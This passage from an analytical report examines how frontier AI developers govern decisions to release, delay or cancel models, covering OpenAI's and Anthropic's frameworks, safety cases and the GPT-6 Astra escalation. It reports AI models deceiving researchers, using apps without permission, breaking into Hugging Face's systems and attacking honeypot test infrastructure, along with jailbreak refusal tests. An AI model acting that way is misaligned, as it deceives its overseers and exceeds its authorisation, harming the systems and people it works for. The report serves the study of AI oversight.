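A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways this deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different terms of release. None of these options is an outright block, although a model with insufficient safeguards will stay out of use as long as the chief executive follows the group's advice. OpenAI tells the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which guards against false blocks more than false releases.

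The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. This person makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. If the group found that testers could fool Tern 2's biology classifier with Morse code, the chief executive could delay the launch, switch off the biology features, or release the model anyway. Leadership can also decide without hearing from the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

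OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But the chief executive makes management's final decision on whether the safeguards meet that standard, and may reject the group's view on it.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. It can review decisions and the process behind them and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But OpenAI can launch a model without the committee's approval, so this check may come only afterwards. A late check is tolerable for a hosted model, which the company can withdraw, but nearly worthless for a model whose weights are already public. Employees provide a weaker check. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so a chief executive who overruled the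 group would struggle to hide it from them.

The framework does not assign the tests to a particular team, so OpenAI can reorganise that work without amending the framework. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for the work, divided by subject, and that no single team had an overview of it. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

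Whichever account is right, separate people now answer for separate risks, and they could miss a risk that combines two subjects. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a model that can both hack and act alone for long periods. Such a model might break out of the systems that contain and monitor it, and the company could then lose track of every other risk too. Someone has to consider the two results together, and the advisory group is the obvious choice.

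### A second framework and an unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It does not change who decides on deployment, and it refers readers to an appendix of the company's older framework for those details. OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the new one.

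The new framework does name the companies that are legally responsible. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks for the purposes of the code. A European regulator therefore has a named company and board to question, even if the decision to release a model was made in San Francisco.

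OpenAI's new framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while the older framework started at thousands of deaths. But the upper two of its three tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the wording of the older High and Critical thresholds almost exactly, so a model has to be just as capable as before to reach them. The new framework adds tiers for loss of control, though OpenAI calls most of them exploratory, and it has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation.

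Under this framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which the framework does not quantify. The company commits to writing down why it accepts the risk and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. For Tern 2, the justification might hold only until someone published a reliable way around the biology classifier. With these conditions written down in advance, the staff who monitor the model after launch know what would reopen the decision.

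In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework. It did so because OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because Astra seemed to be approaching the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a broader approach, covering monitoring, alignment and security during training as well as at deployment. Most of the existing document dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

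The new version does not appear to be out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, still has sections for the same tracked categories and for tests of High and Critical capability. Version 2 is therefore the best guide to how OpenAI decides.

Astra has been the hardest test so far of version 2 of OpenAI's framework. Version 2's rule for Critical models looks strict, since OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but the framework still had no Critical standard on 7 August, when OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. During August, OpenAI paused some training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

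Whether this complied with the rule is unclear, because the framework does not specify where OpenAI has to set out the standard, who has to approve it, or whether a model that only *may* be Critical triggers the halt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It said the safeguards had to stop malicious users from attacking well-defended systems and contain unauthorised actions by the model. It also reported test results, such as Astra refusing 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help. It did not set a pass mark for the next Critical model, name the person who approved the release, or describe the advisory group's recommendation.

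### Vetoes before training

OpenAI has since proposed a stricter procedure for an earlier decision, whether to start or continue a frontier run of reinforcement learning. This form of training rewards a model for good results. Under the guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the team should first write something approaching a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

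According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, a colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a "dissent report". The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. The Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. The leader in charge of the run is personally responsible for the safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews.

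The head of safety therefore gets a veto over training, a power the Safety Advisory Group doesn't have over releases. Suppose a single reviewer would wrongly approve 40% of unsafe runs and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones. If three such reviewers judge independently and each has a veto, only 6.4% of unsafe runs get through, because all three reviewers must miss the problem, but 27% of safe runs are blocked as well.

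Real reviewers are not independent. All three would read the same safety case and would probably miss anything it left out. The dissent report may be worth more than a third veto because it gives the reviewers something to read that the training team didn't write.

OpenAI also lets more junior staff stop work during training. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Spreading this power widely makes sense because an unnecessary pause of a few hours does far less harm than an unnecessary block on a release. The guidelines for training runs are provisional, and OpenAI is working on a framework to codify them. They don't give anyone a veto over a launch.

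### Anthropic: two people decide

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026), staff assess the risks, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Both executives inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

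At OpenAI, the people who judge the safety evidence give advice that the chief executive can reject. Anthropic gives one such person a share in the decision. If that person and the chief executive must both agree, that person can block a release the chief executive wants. How effective this check is depends on who holds the post. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can stand up to a chief executive more easily than a junior safety manager could, but also has a great deal to gain from the company's success.

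Both the board and the trust must approve a decision to go ahead only when the case for it rests largely on risks that other developers already pose. The extra check is sensible because any developer with strong rivals could use that argument for almost any model. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards when a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It has to acknowledge this publicly and stay more protective than the rival, but it doesn't need board approval.

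The requirement's weak point is the word "largely". Suppose Anthropic's argument for releasing a model relied partly on strong classifiers and partly on a rival's model already offering the same help. Someone has to decide which of these the argument relies on more, and if the two executives do so themselves, they also decide whether they need anyone's approval. The board or the trust would judge that better than the people who want the release.

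### From fixed thresholds to argued cases

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy relied on if-then commitments. For example, if a model could seriously help people who have basic technical training make biological weapons, Anthropic could not release it without a specified level of safeguards. The policy also provided for pausing training. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced most of these commitments with risk assessments. Anthropic now describes how its models could cause a catastrophe and what protects against this, then argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. It publishes risk reports, and outsiders review some of them.

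One of these cases became public in August 2026. Anthropic concluded that its most capable models required no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the same month, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold written down more than a year earlier. The companies had different models and evidence, so the contrast doesn't show that either was wrong, but it does show how their methods differ. OpenAI's threshold put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, while Anthropic's conclusion depended on whether the report's argument was sound.

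Anthropic had good reasons to change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, as with the biology results for Claude Mythos 5.1, and a yes-or-no rule works badly when the results are unclear. A threshold also covers only the dangers its writers foresaw, while a safety case can address a new danger as soon as someone notices it. Anthropic also argued that a single company could not meet the strictest safeguards its old policy would eventually have required, such as protection against theft by the most capable states, unless the rest of the industry did the same. If a company knows it will not keep a promise, it is better to say so early than to drop the promise when it takes effect.

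The case against the change is mostly about incentives. A company writing a safety case knows which product a delay would affect and what each week would cost, which it would not know when setting a threshold two years ahead. Thresholds are also easier for outsiders to check. They need only find out whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the company did what it had promised, whereas testing the long argument in a safety case takes experts, time and access to the evidence. Standards can also slip unnoticed, because a company may accept slightly more risk in each safety case than in the last, and each may still look reasonable by comparison. The small regressions described in the previous section add up in the same way when a gate has no floor.

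Moving from thresholds to argued cases loses less precision than it seems to, because the old thresholds also depended on judgement. OpenAI defines High biological capability as "meaningful" help to a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and decides holistically whether a model provides it, so two honest experts could disagree. But Anthropic did give up a default. Under its old policy, a model that had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards was held back, and anyone who wanted to release it had to change the policy first. Under the new policy, they have to write a convincing argument, which is easier and attracts less attention.

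An argued case is also only as strong as its structure, which even a careful reader can misjudge. OpenAI's framework suggests a structure in which the company identifies every plausible way a model could lead to severe harm and covers each with at least one claim about the safeguards. For example, the company might claim that users can't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring catches misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

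Suppose Tern 2 has three such routes to harm, each covered by one claim that has a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 86%. Adding a second independent claim for each route raises the chance that all three routes are covered to 99.3%. But if any trick that gets past the refusals also gets past the monitoring, the second claim adds nothing and the chance stays at 86%. Whether the safeguards fail together therefore matters more than how many there are, and a company that wants to launch has little reason to look hard for shared weaknesses.

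OpenAI calls safety cases for AI "an aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. An engineer can base the safety case for a reactor on physics and decades of operating records, whereas the case for a new AI model rests largely on a few weeks of tests, and the model may behave differently when it is being tested.

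A developer could combine the two methods by keeping a short list of thresholds that stop a release by default and requiring an argued case, with a written dissent, to lift the stop. This would keep the burden of proof on those who want to release, as the old policies did, and still allow judgement about ambiguous tests. OpenAI came close to this with Astra, when a threshold triggered the delay and an argument about safeguards ended it.

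### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also combines thresholds with a committee. In the versions published in 2025, the thresholds are called "critical capability levels". Once a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, and the model can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. This body's approval is required, whereas OpenAI's committee only advises. But outsiders can't tell from the text which body would review a given case, or how independent its members are of the people launching the product.

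Meta's 2025 framework gives the decision to a leadership team, which can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Its highest risk level applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophes the framework lists. A model that only made the catastrophe much easier, or that offered the same help as a rival's model, might not meet this condition.

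xAI set the most precise thresholds. Its framework of August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, and to lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Such precise rules limit the decision-maker's discretion, because anyone with the results can check whether the model passed, and a chief executive can't dispute what the thresholds mean. But they protect the public only if the numbers are well chosen, and xAI's were lenient. A user with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 54% chance of getting through at least once in 15 independent attempts.

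### GitLab: five days to accept a model

Many companies decide whether to deploy models they did not build. GitLab, whose platform programmers use to store code and work on it together, buys models from AI developers and allows five days for a "go" or "no-go" decision on each new one. An AI developer could hardly decide that quickly on a frontier model, since a single in-depth investigation may take longer.

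This speed is easier to defend for a buyer than for a developer. The developer should already have tested whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and GitLab mainly needs to know whether it works well and safely in GitLab's own products. A false block does GitLab less harm, because it can keep using its current model or choose another supplier's. If it approves a model that turns out to be bad, it can switch back. But a buyer cannot retrain the model, and five days is too short to repeat the developer's safety tests. The buyer's gate therefore depends on the developer's, and if the developer has missed a dangerous ability, the buyer will probably miss it too.

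### Who can change the rules, and who chooses the advisers

A chief executive who finds a framework inconvenient can break it, interpret it generously, or amend it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive then decides, as in the standard procedure. The chief executive can therefore rewrite the rules meant to restrain his or her own decisions, though the board can reverse the change.

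OpenAI has used this power to make more than minor changes. When it adopted version 2 of the framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion and left that risk to its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which it judged by criteria it had just introduced. From then on, a model's ability to manipulate people politically, however strong, would no longer have triggered the framework's safeguards.

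Amending the *Frontier Governance Framework* involves more people. The advisory group, several senior officers and executive leadership can all propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI has to present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, and publish them with its reasons within 30 days. Under the text, neither body has to consent. But publication makes it harder to weaken the framework quietly, and the legal department has reason to resist a change that would put the company in breach of the law.

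At Anthropic, changes to the policy have needed the approval of the board, which consults the trust. This is formally a stronger check than OpenAI's, but the board still approved version 3.0. If a board agrees with the chief executive that an old commitment no longer makes sense, the extra step only delays the change.

The advisers' independence matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate appoints the members of its advisory group for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A member who has objected to two launches in a row may reasonably worry about not being reappointed. The group can ask outside experts for an opinion but is not required to, and OpenAI decides when a release warrants third-party testing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three policies that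 stated only an intention to explore oversight by boards or outside parties.

Two small changes would make OpenAI's group harder to ignore while leaving the decision with the chief executive. The board committee could appoint the group's chair. A chief executive who rejected the group's advice could also be required to send the committee written reasons before the launch, when the board could still prevent harm by reversing the decision.

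## What happens when a model is blocked or delayed?

After a block, the developer still has the weights and usually a launch plan. It can cancel that version permanently, delay it until something outside the weights is ready, such as a better misuse classifier, or retrain the model and submit the result as a new candidate. If the model is already public, the developer can withdraw it. News reports often confuse these outcomes, which affect users differently and leave different risks inside the company.

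### OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month. OpenAI had planned to launch the new model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), which drew on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, the biggest expected improvement was in handling tasks without human help.

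Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, explained the decision by saying that GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported its actions truthfully. During internal testing, GPT-6.1 had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had used apps without permission.

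These two faults make each other worse. Suppose Tern 1 oversteps its instructions in 2% of tasks and hides it in 10% of those cases. One task in 500 then contains an overstep that the user never hears about. If Tern 2 doubles both rates, the figure quadruples to one in 125.

Greater independence adds to the problem, because longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. A model that oversteps once in every 1,000 actions will overstep in about 5% of 50-action tasks and 39% of 500-action tasks. GPT-6.1 would have needed a lower rate of overstepping than GPT-6 just to be as safe per task, but its results showed a higher rate.

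It is less clear whether OpenAI had fixed a threshold beforehand. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the model had not met safety standards. Those standards may have come from the alignment tests that OpenAI introduced for GPT-6 Astra. They can't have been the High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which don't cover honesty. But Jain's explanation compares the model with its predecessor, which suggests that OpenAI either had a rule against regressions or made a judgement after seeing the results. Unlike a rule, a judgement might not block the next candidate with the same results.

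Weeks earlier, OpenAI had accepted a different regression when it released GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning was less informative, partly because the model respected restrictions better in tests. GPT-6.1 did worse at respecting restrictions, so OpenAI could not have used that argument again. This may explain the different outcomes, though that is an inference from the company's public explanations. The choice of baseline may also have mattered. If GPT-6 Astra was unusually good at respecting restrictions, GPT-6.1 could have failed the comparison and still been better than older models in daily use.

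### Scrapped or delayed?

Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, wrote that GPT-6.1 "likely faces delays", while Gangwar and Moon wrote that OpenAI had cancelled the launch. Cancellation is the better description, because both the *Journal* and the *Times* reported it and the next Astra model OpenAI released was GPT-6.2.

For users, though, dropping GPT-6.1 meant a delay. If GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November, the date of its system card, users got their upgrade between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have launched. OpenAI was releasing models so quickly that dropping one did it fairly little harm, but a developer with one big launch a year would find the same decision much harder.

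According to Davis (2026), a Substack writer who summarised the *Journal*'s report, OpenAI planned to investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and guardrails, and use the same base model for further research. A base model is the product of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. By reusing the base model, a developer can try again without paying for pretraining a second time.

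The block therefore stopped the launch but not research. That was sensible, since OpenAI would have struggled to find out why the model lied without running it, but it left staff working with a model that was known to overstep. If OpenAI held GPT-6.1 to the alignment tests it had set for GPT-6 Astra, a failure would also have kept most employees from using the model.

The block on GPT-6.1 became permanent once OpenAI cancelled the model, but a successor could pass the gate in more than one way. OpenAI could have retrained the base model so that it overstepped less often, or put a model with much the same tendencies behind better monitoring. The reports from September don't establish which of these led to GPT-6.2. The most informative evidence would be a comparison of GPT-6.2 with both earlier models on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 did badly on. Beating only GPT-6.1 would not mean much,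 because OpenAI had already judged that model unfit to release.

Retraining after a block also creates another opportunity for an unsafe model to pass the gate. Suppose a gate wrongly passes 20% of unsafe candidates. If a developer submits three unsafe versions and the gate's errors are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one passes. With five versions, the chance is 67%. The risk could be higher if the developer trains each version to do well on the tests that the last one failed, since the model may learn to pass those tests without becoming safer. Withholding some tests from the developer until the final decision would help, as would taking the failed attempts into account when interpreting a pass.

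### Anthropic holds back at three points

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay arguing for laws to slow the development of frontier AI. He argued that people are less likely to lose control of a model if its developers stop at signs of trouble, whether by choice or because they are forced to. He also disclosed three ways in which Anthropic had recently held back its own models.

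| What Anthropic held back | Why | Effect on staff use | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General release of new frontier models** | Misuse classifiers below the standard for more capable models | None by itself | Better classifiers |
| **Full internal deployment of one frontier model** | More testing to do, and monitoring and controls to strengthen | Limited use | Completion of that work |
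| **Pretraining of the next model** | More time to improve security and alignment | No model to use yet | Enough progress by January |

Only the delay to pretraining has a stated length, of at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, both reported that this delay applied to pretraining. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) also listed the postponed launches separately. But Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treated the six weeks as a delay to a public release, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also described the decision as a pause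 in release. The postponed models are waiting for better classifiers, however long that takes, so the January date does not apply to them.

### The classifiers and the limits on staff

Of the three, the pause on general release is the most like an ordinary block at a release gate. Anthropic had models it wanted to launch but found that its misuse classifiers were, in Amodei's words, "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company evidently had some standard in mind, but his statement doesn't give a threshold that an outsider could check.

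Safeguards must meet a higher standard as models become more capable. Suppose Tern 1's biology classifier misses one in every 100 requests for help with a weapon, and the invented company that makes it considers that acceptable. If Tern 2 would give ten times as much useful help to anyone who got through, its classifier could miss only one in 1,000 for the expected harm to stay the same. The company could therefore have reason to block Tern 2 even if its classifier were as accurate as Tern 1's.

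A fault in a classifier is easier to fix than a fault in the weights because Anthropic can improve the classifier without changing the model. A delay therefore makes more sense than a cancellation. The improved version is still a new candidate that needs testing, and the classifier has to catch more misuse without blocking more legitimate users. Anthropic may have little room to block more of them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's remark that the company's biology safeguards were strict enough for biologists to joke about them.

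The limits on staff use address a different danger, that a model working inside the company might take actions nobody authorised, as several companies' models had done in tests over the summer. Better misuse classifiers would do little to prevent this. Anthropic let some staff use the model while it kept testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Unlike a complete ban, limited use gives the developer evidence about how the model behaves in real work, but it also leaves some risk from the start.

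### Why stop before pretraining?

The delay to pretraining falls outside the release gate, which applies only to models that already exist. Theft is the clearest example of why a developer would act so early. Someone could steal the weights as soon as training produces them, whether or not the model has passed a release gate, so the protections have to be in place before training begins. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Anthropic had built tightly controlled clusters of computers to guard its models against theft, and had repaired more than 18,000 security flaws inside the company. It is hard to judge how much those repairs matter without knowing how many of the flaws were serious.

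Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Nolan reported that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that existing Claude models stayed available. Users will notice the delay only if the next model arrives later than it otherwise would have.

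Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. He said the company would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but Anthropic itself decides whether it is satisfied. It had set more specific conditions a few months earlier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its old job. If Anthropic published similar criteria for pretraining, outsiders could judge in January whether it had kept to them. The evaluators it has let into the company, from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, might be able to check criteria too sensitive to publish.

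Six weeks is a long delay in this industry. Amodei says the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and Chinese models usually trail them by no more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and 12–23% of a lead of six to twelve months. But the next model may not be six weeks late, because Anthropic could make up some of the time by using more computing power or shortening a later stage of training. If it made up the time by shortening the safety testing, the delay would have achieved little.

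Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. The rise counts against the claim that shareholders will punish every safety delay, but one day's price is weak evidence, especially as the company published its encryption research at about the same time.

Anthropic is also trying a delay that doesn't depend on evidence. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to improve later ones. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait is easy for an outsider to verify, but it protects no one unless somebody uses the time to test the model and can extend the wait if the results are bad. It also gives the developer little reason to improve its safeguards, because the wait ends on the same day whatever the company does. According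 to Johnson, Amodei prefers pauses that last until safeguards catch up, because they create incentives to build safer technology. By that reasoning, the pause on launches should do more good than the 14-day wait.

### Earlier blocks

Anthropic had already delayed a model for longer than this. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, and on 7 April it announced that Mythos was too powerful for public release, as The Next Web reported. Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Anthropic then released a public version, Fable, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. It still considered Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, too great a cyber risk to release publicly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

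Amodei said that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" through that delay. Constantin reported that Anthropic said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If a rival took about eight months to come close, Anthropic had no general release for half of that time. But a large part of the delay's purpose was to give the partners time to find and fix flaws before attackers could use a comparable model, and they had those months to do so.

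A government can block a model after a company has released it. The American government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos in June, soon after Fable's release, and Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported that Anthropic disagreed with the decision. Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The models were unavailable for only 19 days, but a withdrawal is harder on users than a late launch, because they may already rely on the model for their work and have no time to prepare.

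In August Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI was the first leading developer to reveal such a pause and Anthropic was the second, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

Anthropic also stopped outside evaluators from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own tests. Gizmodo noted that the company had not said when outside testing would resume. Pausing was a reasonable precaution, since the models had broken into real systems during tests, but it takes away evidence needed for release decisions. Until testing resumes, the developer can either release models with less information or delay their release.

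Blocks predate the current safety frameworks and are not limited to these two companies. In November 2022, Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, three days after launch, when users showed that it wrote convincing falsehoods. In June 2023, it announced Voicebox, a speech generator, but kept the model and its code private because of the risk of misuse, this time acting before anyone outside the company could misuse the model.

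### The blocks nobody hears about

These cases became public for reasons that don't apply to most blocks. Two major newspapers reported the cancellation of GPT-6.1, which was weeks from launch. Anthropic's restrictions became known because Amodei listed them to support a proposal for legislation. His "Race to the Top" strategy depends on publicity because it works by showing competitors, recruits and customers that responsible practices are possible. A company without that strategy has less reason to disclose problems such as a new model lying to its staff.

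Outsiders would not notice most delays. If a developer has not announced a date, it can release a model in June instead of April without anyone outside knowing that the model failed a test in between. Retraining is even harder to see, because a model that fails, is retrained for a month and then passes appears to have gone through ordinary development. Even Amodei's disclosure did not name the models, referring only to "new frontier models" and "a frontier model".

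The public cases probably misrepresent the mix of cancellations and delays as well as the total number of blocks. Suppose a developer blocks 20 candidates, cancelling two and delaying 18. If outsiders hear about both cancellations but only one delay in six, they will count five blocks and conclude that 40% of them end in cancellation, when the real figure is 10%. Outsiders don't know the real numbers, so they can't correct the public count with any confidence.

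Conversely, a company that is short of chips or has a disappointing model may prefer to call the delay a safety decision. Its announcement is more credible if it names the test the model failed, because staff and later evaluators can contradict a false claim. OpenAI named two regressions in GPT-6.1, so by that measure its account is better evidence of a working gate than Anthropic's delay of a model it had not begun to train.

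## What happens when the answer is neither yes nor no?

A developer that escalates a case can run more tests, hand the decision to more senior or outside people, or strengthen the safeguards and narrow access to the model. These remedies suit different problems, and the wrong one can take weeks without helping the developer decide.

More testing helps when the facts are uncertain. If Tern 2's classifier has to stop 95% of attacks and stops 97 of the first 100, its true rate could still be below 95%, and a larger test could show whether it is.

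If the staff agree on the scores but not on whether those scores amount to "meaningful" help for a novice, someone has to interpret the standard, because further tests won't settle the disagreement. That person should preferably have less to gain from the launch than the product team. If everyone already agrees that Tern 2 can provide too much virology knowledge, the developer has to build a better classifier or offer the model to fewer people. Sending the decision to a more senior reviewer won't make the model safer.

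### GPT-6 Astra: four weeks in escalation

GPT-6 Astra went through all of these steps between 7 August and 3 September 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Kind of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| **7 August** | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules | More tests, stronger safeguards |
| **18 August** | Kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones | More tests |
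| **28 August** | Restarted a large training run under stricter requirements | Stronger safeguards |
| **1 September** | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient | Senior decision |
| **3 September** | Released Astra without its most advanced hacking functions, which it reserved for a small group | Narrower access |

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. Then, on the night of 6 August, it concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

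OpenAI then tested whether Astra met that definition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score came partly from memorized answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's best success rate on it was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family. During this testing, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

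A score of 31.5% doesn't show whether a model can break into "many" well-protected systems, so OpenAI also tried Astra on real software. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser, but the experts realised that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

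Irregular, an outside security firm, got a more mixed result. It gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and OpenAI reported in its system card that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these results as a reason to label the model only High, but it chose the stricter label, Critical. That was sensible, because wrongly labeling a model High could leave a dangerous model with too few safeguards, whereas the opposite mistake mostly adds extra ones.

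OpenAI then made the decision to launch through its ordinary procedure, in which the Safety Advisory Group advises and the company's leadership decides, so the escalation did not involve a higher authority than usual.

OpenAI did bring in more outsiders. Besides Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Apollo Research and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested Astra before launch, and four private firms attacked its safeguards. OpenAI also told the American government about the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official described the delay as voluntary. Under OpenAI's framework, these outsiders could inform the decision-makers, but none of them had a vote or could stop the launch.

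### What the safeguard tests measured

OpenAI published a prominent test result for each of the two dangers its safeguards had to cover: misuse by criminals and unauthorised actions by the model.

On misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests were jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and other AI models had written them to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore bound to do badly, so the comparison exaggerates how much Astra improved. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise the attacks used in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. OpenAI also switched off the classifiers and other outer protections, so the 91.5% is most useful as a measure of one layer of protection and probably understates how well the finished product resists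 attack.

The second result came from a honeypot, a tempting target that testers plant to see whether a model will attack it. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test its models had been working on when they broke into Hugging Face. It then hid a second copy of the answer in the test infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure in 56% of runs according to OpenAI's announcement of 1 September, or 55.4% according to the system card. In an updated version of the test later in September, the rate was 59.6%. Astra did not attack the infrastructure in any version, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately.

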